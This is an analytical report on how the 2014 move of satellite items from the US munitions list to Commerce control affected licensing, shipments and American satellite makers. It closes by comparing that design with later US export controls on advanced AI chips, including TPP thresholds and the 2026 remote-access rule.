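The agencies can reasonably answer that they were never trying to match the market. They also have a reason to move slowly, because they can later raise a limit that is losing companies sales, but they cannot recover telescopes that companies have already exported under a limit that was too high.

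This argument does not explain the delays over less sensitive exports. BIS processed license applications for three close allies for years without denying any, and it left thousands of minor parts under a catch-all that it later judged too strict. The agencies had little new to learn about the risk in these cases, but they had no deadline to act. The main revisions came after a White House body took up the subject.

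An expiry date on each numerical limit would have forced a decision. But if State and Commerce disagreed, a limit could lapse and release a sensitive telescope that neither had decided to release. A safer version would move items covered by an expired munitions limit to the stricter Commerce level created in 2017, where the government still reviews most sales.

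## What license and shipment records show

State and Commerce had planned to check the 2014 rules against license and shipment data, and Commerce published much of that data. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew the published data from its own licensing system and from the Automated Export System, where exporters report what they ship.

Between June 27, 2014, and June 30, 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security processed 6,750 license applications for 9x515 items and approved 5,743 of them, or 85.1 percent. Over the same seven years, exporters made 23,112 shipments worth $10.5 billion.

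Counts of license applications and shipments measure different things. One application can cover several years of planned sales to a customer. A shipment is everything one seller sends to one recipient on the same vehicle on the same day, so a box of brackets and a finished satellite can each count as one shipment. Many shipments don't need an application.

The release that runs to June 2023 appears to be the last in the series. By then, applications had reached 8,175, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Licensing of 600-Series, 9x515, and Firearms Items*.

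### Applications and decisions

BIS denied only 97 of the 8,175 applications (1.2 percent). It approved 7,019 (85.9 percent) and returned 1,020 without action (12.5 percent), which it does when, for example, the form lacks information or the export needs no license. The other 39 were licenses that BIS later revoked, 34 of them for Russia. Excluding the returned and revoked cases, BIS approved 98.6 percent.

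Applications for satellite items still fared worse than those for the military goods in the 600 series. BIS denied 0.3 percent of the 600 series applications and returned 9.3 percent. The policy of refusing all 9x515 exports to China may explain some of the difference, but BIS does not appear to have published its denials by country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Fourth USML to CCL Regulatory Change* (2019) gives yearly figures for the first four and a half years.

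| Year | Approved | Returned without action | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (from June 27) | 136 | 79 | 5 | 220 |
| 2015 | 1,044 | 165 | 38 | 1,247 |
| 2016 | 897 | 227 | 22 | 1,146 |
| 2017 | 1,053 | 170 | 18 | 1,241 |
| 2018 | 798 | 84 | 8 | 890 |

The 2014 total is low because most items moved to Commerce only in November. Exporters could also keep using their existing State licenses for up to two years after that, according to the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *Export Control Reform Spacecraft/Satellites*, so the early Commerce figures leave out some of the trade. BIS returned more than a third of applications in 2014 but fewer than a tenth in 2018, probably in part because exporters had learned the new rules.

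Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives about 800 applications a year in 2019 and 2020 and about 750 a year in 2021 and 2022. The number stayed well below the 1,500 a year that BIS predicted when it published the rule.

The later figures may be unreliable, because BIS reported 110 denials up to June 2021 but only 97 up to June 2023. A running total cannot fall unless someone corrects or reclassifies old cases, and BIS did not explain the drop.

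### Where the shipments went

The table shows nine of the fifteen largest destinations by value from June 2014 to June 2021. Each average is the value divided by the number of shipments.

| Destination | Shipments | Value ($ million) | Average shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Guiana | 91 | 2,550 | $28.0 million |
| France | 2,559 | 1,931 | $755,000 |
| Japan | 3,081 | 914 | $296,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 10 | 585 | $58.5 million |
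| United Kingdom | 2,156 | 397 | $184,000 |
| Brazil | 27 | 339 | $12.6 million |
| India | 902 | 276 | $306,000 |
| Germany | 3,690 | 256 | $69,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 230 | $57.6 million |

French Guiana and Kazakhstan rank high because of their launch sites, the Guiana Space Center and Baikonur. When a manufacturer flies a finished satellite to French Guiana, the shipment counts as an export to French Guiana, even if the satellite's owner is in another country. The two destinations received 0.4 percent of the shipments but 30 percent of the value. Germany received more shipments than anywhere else, but their low average value suggests that most contained parts.

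Launch sites do not explain the large sums for Brazil and Saudi Arabia or, even more clearly, for Panama, which had received a single shipment, worth $131.6 million, by the end of 2016. The shipments to these countries were probably whole satellites that exporters recorded under the owner's country, perhaps because the launch took place in the United States. The ranking therefore mixes launch sites, satellite owners and foreign manufacturers, so it does not show which countries bought the most from the United States.

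A few satellites can also determine a country's rank for years. Brazil's eight shipments through the end of 2016 totaled $332 million, and the next nineteen added less than $8 million.

Some of the published tables contain obvious errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Fourth Rule of USML to CCL Regulatory Change* (2021), which runs to December 2020, lists 5,944 shipments for Saudi Arabia and eight for India. Four months earlier, the bureau's *The Fourth USML to CCL Regulatory Change* (2020) listed four for Saudi Arabia and 824 for India. The dollar values are consistent with the editions before and after, so the error seems confined to the shipment counts.

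### Licenses, STA and exports without a license

Of the $10.5 billion shipped by June 2021, $6.6 billion (63.2 percent) moved under individual licenses. Another $2.6 billion (24.8 percent) moved under STA, the license exception for close allies. Exports that needed no license, which were shipments to Canada and the less hardened microcircuits in 9A515.e, came to $755 million (7.2 percent). Smaller exceptions, such as those for temporary exports and replacement parts, covered the rest.

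These are shares of value, so they are a poor guide to the experience of a company that ships brackets. One expensive satellite sent to Kazakhstan under a license counts for more than hundreds of boxes of parts sent to Germany under STA.

STA's share of the value shipped nearly doubled in one quarter, from 10.9 percent by the end of 2016 to 21.2 percent three months later, according to successive editions of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Applications and U.S. Exports* (2017). In that quarter, the total for STA rose by $533 million, and the total for France rose by $528 million on only 125 more shipments. A few very large deliveries to France would explain both increases better than a sudden change in how companies used the exception. STA's share reached almost 29 percent in 2018 before declining.

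STA covers a larger share of the value of satellite exports than of military exports. By June 2023 it covered 12.8 percent of the value of 600 series exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Exports of 600-Series, 9x515, Firearms Items under BIS Authorization* (2023). That is about half the satellite share. The difference is consistent with STA's looser conditions for satellite parts, but the two groups of goods also go to different countries.

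Companies still apply for many licenses to countries where STA is available. Japan and France, both eligible from the start, rank second and third by number of approved 9x515 licenses. India ranks first, and its monthly number of approvals barely changed in the first few years after BIS made it eligible for STA in August 2018. BIS had approved 631 licenses for India by the end of September 2018, or about 12 a month, according to its *Licensing Statistics of 600-series and 9x515 Items*. The total reached 1,011 by June 2021, and approvals fell to about seven a month only in the two years after that.

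BIS did not explain why these exporters applied for licenses. Some were presumably selling items that STA excludes, such as sensitive source code and technology. Others may have preferred to get a license rather than collect signed statements from every buyer. Either way, adding a country to the STA group did not quickly reduce the number of licenses.

### Approved value and shipped value

By June 2021, BIS had approved 9x515 licenses worth $128.3 billion, but exporters had shipped only $6.6 billion under licenses, about 5 percent of that sum. Using the value of approved licenses to measure trade would therefore greatly overstate it.

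Some gap between licensed and recorded exports is normal, because Commerce licenses sales that companies hope to make as well as those already agreed. In draft slides about firearms exports, the Commerce Department (2023) called this "aspirational licensing" and estimated that companies generally export less than 20 percent of the quantities on their licenses. Licenses can also cover design data sent electronically and re-exports between foreign countries, neither of which appears in US shipment records.

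But 5 percent is low even by that standard, and the approved total is doubtful. In 2021 BIS valued all 9x515 applications since 2014 at $129.7 billion. In its release for June 2023, it valued the cumulative total at only about $37.5 billion, even though that total included 1,425 more applications.

A likely reason is that BIS now counts only the value of the items under the relevant ECCN, not the whole application, according to a footnote in the later release. If a company applies to export $1 million of satellite parts together with $99 million of unrelated equipment, counting the whole application adds $100 million to the satellite total, while counting by ECCN adds $1 million. The 2021 release has no such footnote.

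The footnote does not establish what caused the drop, however. The 600 series total rose from $229.0 billion to $291.8 billion, though it might have been expected to fall too if BIS had made the same change for every group of goods.

The older releases also show that most of the satellite total was added within a single year. In September 2017 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported a combined $138.7 billion in 600 series and 9x515 applications. A year later the combined total was $272.9 billion, including $123.6 billion for satellites. If the 600 series grew about as fast in that year as it did in the next, satellite applications were worth about $14 billion in September 2017 and grew by roughly $110 billion over the following twelve months. Over the next 33 months the satellite total rose by $6 billion.

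A few very large applications in which satellite items were a minor part would produce this pattern, because counting by ECCN would remove most of their value. So would a mistyped figure that BIS later corrected. Either way, the smaller total is more believable. By June 2023, BIS had approved $35.5 billion on the new count, and exporters had shipped $12.5 billion of 9x515 items, with or without a license. If about 63 percent of that trade was still shipped under licenses, companies had shipped about 22 percent of the approved value, close to the Commerce Department's estimate for firearms.

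### Whether total licensing fell

Judging whether the reform reduced licensing requires State's figures from before the transfer as well as Commerce's, because every 9x515 application is new to Commerce by definition. BIS published an average that State had supplied.

Before the transfer, State received 361 applications a month for Category XV, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Applications and U.S. Exports* (2018). By September 2018 the average had fallen 85.9 percent to 51, the largest drop for any group of munitions that the reform affected. Exporters' total applications fell less, because they were by then sending Commerce 89 a month for the items that had moved. The two agencies together received 140 a month, about 61 percent fewer than State had received alone.

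This is good evidence that total licensing fell. The drop of 221 licenses a month in the combined total is plausible because STA was designed to replace most licenses for parts going to close allies, and the ones the Pentagon reviewed in 2011 came to about 161 a month.

Part of the drop in applications may come from larger licenses, though. One Commerce license can replace several State licenses for separate contracts, so applications could fall more than the amount of trade under review. Demand for satellites may also have changed. And exporters who switched to STA took on record-keeping that application counts don't include.

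The comparison ends in September 2018. State stopped supplying its figures because the decline had been stable for two years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Statistics of 600-Series and 9x515 Items*. That was a good reason to expect little change across the munitions list as a whole, but the series can't show how later revisions affected satellite licensing at State.

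The releases do not give the value of the same items shipped under State Department licenses before 2014, so the $10.5 billion could be an increase, a decrease or no change.

### Decision times and sales never attempted

Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department appears to have published average decision times for satellite licenses before and after the transfer. The available averages cover all applications to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, and only about 2 percent of those are for satellite items.

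Some exporters had feared that goods arriving from the munitions list would overwhelm the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Export Law Blog (2015) concluded from the bureau's 2014 statistics that this had not happened, although most satellite items had moved only in the last weeks of that year. Marine Link reported that BIS took an average of 38 days per application in fiscal 2023. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* gives averages of 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025, and attributes some of the delay in 2025 to a 43-day government shutdown. Satellite exporters may therefore wait longer now than they did a few years ago, but the averages do not show whether satellite applications follow the general trend.

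Even a comparable average from the State Department would not capture the whole difference in waiting time, because Commerce applicants can apply before they have a contract and exporters using License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) do not wait for a decision.

Both databases also include only what American companies have filed. If a French manufacturer chooses a European valve because it expects trouble with American rules, no one files a license application that BIS could deny. A low denial rate can therefore occur with many lost sales or very few, and estimating their number requires evidence from the companies themselves.

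## Whether the change helped American satellite makers

Before the 2014 transfer, the US government twice required space companies to complete surveys that included questions about what export controls had cost them. Their answers show the harm that the reform was meant to remedy. The evidence on whether it did is weaker, because the satellite market changed greatly in the same years.

### What companies said they had lost

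For the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Commerce Department surveyed 274 companies and business units, and 202 responded. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales between 2003 and 2006 because of State Department licensing, or about $588 million a year. The losses equaled about 1 percent of the industry's revenue, most of which came from American customers, but Hoffner points out that they equaled about 17 percent of foreign sales.

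The companies mainly blamed delays. The State Department denied fewer than 1 percent of their applications, but took more than three months on average to approve an agreement to give a foreign company technical assistance. The estimate leaves out markets that companies never tried to enter.

The same companies reported losing only $671,000 under Commerce's rules over the four years, on sales of about $210 million. They lost the $2.35 billion under State's rules, on sales of $13.3 billion. This suggests that they could gain from a move to Commerce, although the few space products that Commerce then controlled were presumably the less sensitive ones.

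Small suppliers had the heaviest compliance burden for their size. Compliance cost prime contractors about 1 percent of their foreign sales, but it cost makers of simpler parts and materials almost 8 percent of theirs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected answers for its "Deep Dive" survey between June 2012 and April 2013. Of the 3,780 organizations that replied, 995 had used the export control system for space products or services. About 35 percent of those 995 said they had lost sales to foreign competitors between 2009 and 2012.

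Each organization chose a range for its losses, and BIS added up the ranges to estimate a total of $988 million to $2 billion. Most of the losses were small, with 226 organizations losing less than $2 million each. Another 34 lost more than $10 million, including two that lost more than $100 million.

The reported losses total between $247 million and $500 million a year, less than in the 2007 survey even though almost nineteen times as many organizations replied. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower total does not prove that losses had fallen, but it gives no sign that they were growing before the reform.

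The Deep Dive also asked about other effects. Hoffner reproduces the shares, which appear to refer to the 995 exporters.

| Reported effect of export controls | Share of exporters |
|---|---|
| Avoided exporting products under State's rules | 25.7% |
| Led foreign companies to avoid American products or design them out | 22.5% |
| Led foreign companies to offer "ITAR-free" products | 19.7% |
| Avoided exporting products under Commerce's rules | 15.0% |
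| Changed research and development spending | 10.1% |
| Abandoned or changed a line of business | 8.3% |
| Moved production or research abroad | 1.9% |

One company said customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice". Another company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian company that made products for satellites. The buyer said the magnets were not controlled, but the seller found the rules too hard to interpret and did not want to take the risk.

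The fourth row of the table is a reason for caution about the reform, because these companies were avoiding the system to which most satellite parts would soon move. Some of them seem to have confused the two systems. Of the 201 organizations that said they had avoided exports under Commerce's rules, 27 mentioned State's rules in their explanations.

Both surveys rest on the companies' own estimates. A seller rarely knows exactly why a foreign customer chose a competitor, and it may prefer to blame regulations rather than its own price. Many respondents also wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to report large losses. But the estimates could also be too low, because companies could not count lost sales they never heard about.

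The industry's estimates were higher. In May 2012 the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, estimated that manufacturers had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009 (Space War, *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*, 2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the 2007 survey's figure. More than 70 percent of respondents to the association's own survey reported lost sales (Aerospace Industries Association, *Satellite Export Reform Critical to U.S. National Security and Space Industrial Base*). The association was campaigning for the reform, so the government's lower figures are safer to rely on.

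### Hoffner's case against the usual story

Supporters of the reform often cited the decline in the American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue after Congress returned satellites to the munitions list. According to the Air Force study, the share was 63 percent in 1996–1998, 52 percent in 1999–2001 and 42 percent in 2002–2006.

Hoffner replied in 2020 that the share was already returning to its old level by 2009. It reached 69 percent in 2013, while the munitions rules still applied. The Deep Dive nevertheless repeated the old comparison and left out the recovery.

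The 69 percent figure is correct, but it is a weak measure of competition for foreign customers. The Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015) shows that US government contracts provided 75 percent of American satellite manufacturing revenue in 2014. A few expensive spy satellites can therefore raise the American share even while exporters lose business.

Orders for commercial geostationary satellites are a better measure. These satellites stay above one point on the equator, and for decades they carried most of the world's satellite television. American manufacturers won 64 of the 111 orders announced from 2010 to 2014, or 58 percent. They had built 72 percent of the commercial geostationary satellites launched from 1994 to 1998 and 62 percent of those launched from 2002 to 2006. Orders and launches are not quite the same measure, but these figures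 show no return to the American share of the 1990s. They support Hoffner's broader point that the munitions rules had not pushed American companies out of the market.

Hoffner's next objection is that the Satellite Industry Association records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The high American share in 1996–1998 therefore came partly from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when, according to Hoffner, the munitions rules still applied.

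The Air Force study partly allowed for the delay by treating 1999–2001 as a transition period. Hoffner also overstates how similar the early 1990s were to the years after 1999. State had already moved some communications satellites to Commerce in 1992, and Congress added new launch safeguards in 1998. But the delay does rule out European satellites sold as free of US munitions controls, a popular explanation for the fall in market share, as the cause of the earlier decline. The first of these satellites was not launched until April 2005.

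Hoffner attributes much of that decline to the collapse of the dot-com boom. Iridium and Globalstar, two American operators of large satellite constellations, went bankrupt, and Teledesic canceled its planned constellation. In the Air Force study's data, the American share of all commercial communications satellites launched fell by 19 percentage points, from 84 percent in 1994–1998 to 65 percent in 2002–2006. Among geostationary satellites alone, which exclude these constellations, it fell by 10 points.

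The end of the constellation boom therefore seems to explain about half of the fall. Export controls may explain some of the rest, but so may European governments' direct investment in their commercial satellite manufacturers.

Hoffner's last major objection is that the reform did not help with the customers who most wanted satellites without American parts. These customers wanted to launch from China or sell there, and Congress kept its ban on doing either with American parts. This is true, but China accounted for a small share of American companies' complaints. The 2007 survey asked companies where export controls were a barrier. Among mentions of the eleven countries named most often, France, Germany, Japan, Italy, Britain and Canada together accounted for 68 percent, and China for 15 percent. The reform eased exports to all six allies.

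Hoffner also notes that hardly anyone was still selling "ITAR-free" satellites by 2014. But a European manufacturer can replace a single American part without advertising the whole satellite as free of American controls. One example in the Air Force study is the SED-26 star tracker, which was redesigned with French components after the European Space Agency studied the effect of the munitions rules. The American supplier then loses a sale, but the American share of the market for whole satellites does not change.

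The critique is therefore stronger against the claim that munitions controls caused the United States to lose its lead in satellites than against the complaints of parts suppliers. Hoffner accepts that licensing costs did limit the commercial market.

### Revenue, orders and exports after 2014

The American share of manufacturing revenue has shown no steady trend since the transfer. The figures in the table come from the Satellite Industry Association's 2015 report and three of its later publications: *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2017), *Historic Number of Launches Powers Commercial Satellite Industry Growth* (2025) and *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026). The 2023 figures are calculated from the growth rates reported for 2024.

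| Year of launch | World manufacturing revenue ($ billion) | American share |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15.7 | 69% |
| 2014 | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2015 | 16.0 | 59% |
| 2016 | 13.9 | 64% |
| 2023 | about 17 | about 46% |
| 2024 | 20.0 | 69% |
| 2025 | 20.4 | 47% |

Because of the delay between order and launch, the figures for 2015 and 2016 mostly describe satellites that customers ordered before the reform. Later figures cover satellites ordered after it, but they vary too much from year to year to show its effect. The American share rose by about 23 percentage points in 2024 and fell by 22 in 2025.

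Government satellites probably caused much of this movement. *The satellite industry continues the trend of moderate revenue growth*, a summary of the association's report on 2024, attributes that year's growth in manufacturing revenue to valuable government missions. BryceTech's *2019 State of the Satellite Industry* (2019) similarly credited several expensive intelligence and military satellites for the 26 percent rise in worldwide revenue in 2018.

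Analysts' estimates for the same year can differ widely. The Satellite Industry Association's world total grew by about 2 percent in 2025, while Space Foundation's *Global Space Economy Report* (2026) found that commercial satellite manufacturing revenue grew by 67.2 percent.

A rule change affects orders sooner than revenue. The association's 2017 report gives the number of commercial geostationary satellites ordered each year.

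| Year of order | American manufacturers | European manufacturers | Others | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 57% |
| 2011 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 2012 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 2013 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 65% |
| 2014 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 57% |
| 2015 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| 2016 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 59% |

In the two years after most of the new rules took effect, American companies won 21 of 34 satellite orders, or 62 percent. If their share had stayed the same as in the previous five years, they would have won about 20. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The counts also include orders from American operators, which the reform would have affected much less.

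Export values do not show clearly whether the change helped either. Exporters shipped about $1.5 billion of 9x515 items a year between mid-2014 and mid-2021, but the available figures from before the reform cover different things. In the 2007 survey, companies' sales under State licenses averaged $3.3 billion a year, while their foreign sales of spacecraft and components were only about $440 million.

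Exports fell by more than half compared with the $3.3 billion figure, but more than tripled compared with the $440 million figure. Neither comparison is fair. The $3.3 billion can include services and products that stayed on the munitions list. The $440 million counts sales to foreign customers, whereas the later shipment records also include American-owned satellites sent to foreign launch sites.

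### The shift to constellations

The reformers wrote the rules for a market that began to shrink soon afterward. Customers ordered 28 commercial geostationary satellites in 2010 but only 17 in 2016. Most new satellites now go into low orbits as parts of constellations that can contain thousands of satellites. In Analysys Mason's *Satellite manufacturing and launch services*, a discussion of the industry in 2024, the host said the geostationary business was in transition and called the rest "just gangbusters".

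SpaceX's Starlink, which provides internet access, accounted for about 60 percent of all active satellites in 2025, according to the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026). Communications satellites made up 82 percent of all satellites launched that year, compared with 31 percent in the 2010s.

Starlink greatly increases the number of American-made satellites, but that increase is weak evidence about the effect of export controls. SpaceX builds the satellites in the United States, launches them there on its own rockets and controls them in orbit, so it does not have to persuade a foreign customer to buy them.

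American companies built 83 percent of the commercially procured satellites launched in 2025 but earned 47 percent of manufacturing revenue. The average foreign-built satellite therefore brought in about five and a half times as much as the average American one. Such a gap is to be expected when one country mass-produces small satellites and others still build more large ones. Neither percentage measures how well American companies compete for orders from abroad.

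SpaceX probably also reduced demand for satellites without American parts. One of their main attractions was that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. American companies had about 20 percent of the international commercial launch market in 2002–2006, according to the Air Force study, but they won 11 of the 22 commercial launch orders in 2014. As American launches became easier to buy, fewer operators had reason to want a satellite that could fly on a Chinese rocket. This would have happened even if satellites had stayed on the munitions list.

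### What companies gained and still complained about

The clearest benefit was that selling to allies became easier. Before the reform, one respondent to the Deep Dive said that foreign customers were often surprised to hear that licensing might add six months to a contract. License Exception STA removed this wait for most parts going to close allies. BIS found that 13 of the 20 leading destinations for space exports qualified for STA, and that exporters had named 754 customers in those countries.

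Combined monthly applications to State and Commerce fell by about 61 percent, which suggests that many companies saved time but does not show that they sold more. For example, if a French manufacturer had already redesigned its satellites to avoid using an American valve, the American supplier had lost that customer before its paperwork became easier.

Companies had to learn the Commerce Department's rules to get these benefits, and many still had to follow State's as well. In the Deep Dive, 405 organizations asked for more information about export licensing, and 44 percent of them already used space-related export controls. Both surveys came before the reform, so neither could measure the burden it added.

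Small suppliers had the most to gain from simpler licensing, but they had fewer staff to study the new rules. BIS identified 1,288 organizations that supplied products the reform might affect but did not yet use the export control system. About 93 percent were small businesses, and BIS hoped some would export for the first time. The license and shipment totals it later published do not show how many did. Some small companies may have noticed little change, because they leave licensing to the larger companies that buy their parts.

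Much of what industry told the agencies after 2014 concerned products that stayed restricted, such as crewed spacecraft and imaging satellites with large telescopes. These complaints do not mean that the reform had failed, because the agencies had asked what to change, and companies satisfied with the new rules had little reason to write.

### Evidence that would isolate the effect

The most direct test would be to ask the same organizations the Deep Dive's question about lost sales again. Researchers could then compare companies whose products moved to Commerce with those whose products stayed on the munitions list. If losses fell equally in both groups, the cause was probably something other than the reform, such as growing demand. A larger fall among companies whose products moved would be good evidence that the reform helped.

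Sales of parts offer a better test of the change than sales of whole satellites. With about 17 geostationary orders a year, one contract changes the American share by almost six percentage points. Exporters make thousands of shipments of parts, so a moderate change in sales would be easier to distinguish from chance.

The October 2024 revision eased exports of most spacecraft parts to Japan, while parts going to Canada already needed no license. If sales of these parts to the two countries had grown at similar rates before the revision, and sales to Japan then grew faster, the lighter rules would be a likely cause. This comparison would measure the effect of removing STA's paperwork. Leaving the munitions list probably had a larger effect, but measuring it would require State Department shipment records from before 2014, matched to the items that moved.

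European manufacturers' parts lists would provide the missing evidence about sales that American companies never attempted. They would show how much of each satellite's value came from American suppliers before and after the reform, and whether manufacturers returned to American parts they had earlier replaced. Any return would probably be slow, because a manufacturer uses the same basic satellite design for many years and has little reason to test and approve an American valve while the European one works.

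## Applying the design to AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls exports of the chips that train and run AI models. It uses many of the same tools that it uses for satellites: measurable performance limits, country groups, license exceptions and end-use rules. But these chips did not come from the munitions list. Since October 2022, BIS has been adding restrictions to products that companies could previously sell almost anywhere, so chip controls have mostly tightened, whereas the satellite reform loosened controls.

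### How BIS measures a chip

Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List covers the most powerful chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original limits, which now depend mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

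A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A chip running an AI model mostly performs these operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the server version of its H100. That speed assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The regulations count the speed without the shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion. Nvidia already counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so this figure includes the factor of two. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

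A chip falls under the strictest paragraph, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter. Without this second test, a manufacturer could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed below 4,800.

Nvidia has twice designed chips to fall just below the limits. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections, the A800. BIS dropped the connection test in 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold for one of the lesser controls.

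TPP also doesn't account for how fast a chip reads data from its memory. The H20 does this faster than the H100, which helps in running a trained model. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. BIS used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that takes the place of a public rule. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

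### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required chip licenses mainly for countries that raised concerns about national security, missiles or arms embargoes, and for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement to the whole world. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the framework's three tiers of countries.

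| Level | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies | No individual license |
| Tier 2 | Most other countries | License, with a presumption of approval up to a national quota |
| Tier 3 | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | License, with a presumption of denial |

The quota for a typical Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, describes an exception for small orders that let one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

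The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest that chip controls have come to the satellite design. Like the rules for 9x515 items, it required a license for nearly every country, made an exception for close allies and refused exports to China. But its group of trusted countries was half the size of the group in the satellite rules. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland could receive American satellites under License Exception STA, yet the AI Diffusion Rule put all three in Tier 2. The satellite rules also had no quotas, because nobody was concerned about how many commercial satellites a country like Poland might accumulate.

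Chipmakers objected to the scale of the system. BIS had said the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called this "simply incorrect", because the rule covered many mainstream products, including consumer ones, whatever their use or the size of the cluster. The complaint had some basis, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285, above the 4,800 limit.

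Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It did not publish the rescission for another eighteen months. Until then, exporters had to work with both a published rule that the government had said it would not enforce and older requirements that it still enforced. In May 2026, BIS reminded them that the older license requirements for companies headquartered in China still applied.

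### The interim rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights, and added two new license requirements.

The first concerns countries that BIS considers unusually likely to let chips pass on to prohibited buyers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Commerce can add other countries, and it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

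The second concerns rented computing power. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. As Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data center in a third country could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that required a license to ship to China.

The new rule restricts the chips that go into the data center, but still does not treat renting as an export. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere abroad will give more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

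Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule addresses some obvious workarounds. Facilities that share work as a single system count together. A data center that begins serving Chinese companies after buying its chips also needs a license, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

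### How many chips reach the threshold

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. Companies usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so 95 servers, which hold 760 chips, would exceed it. Using Nvidia's advertised speed with sparsity would give 379 chips, half the correct number.

The same calculation for other chips uses their manufacturers' published speeds without sparsity.

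| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | 334 |

The 95 H100 servers would draw about one megawatt, which is little for a modern data center. But if 757 H100s, one fewer than the rule allows without a license, ran for a year at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, they would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

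The example also shows a weakness in the measure. TPP measures processing speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, but not how long the customer keeps it. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets more total computation than one that rents 7,000 for a month, but only the second rental exceeds the threshold.

### Selling chips directly to China

BIS allows some sales to China itself. Under its rule of January 15, 2026 (available from govinfo), BIS reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It previously presumed that it would refuse these applications. The H200 and MI325X qualify, but the B200 does not. The 21,000 limit is less than half a percent above the MI325X's TPP, so BIS seems to have set it to fit particular products.

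The exporter must certify several things to get this review:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.
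- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment.

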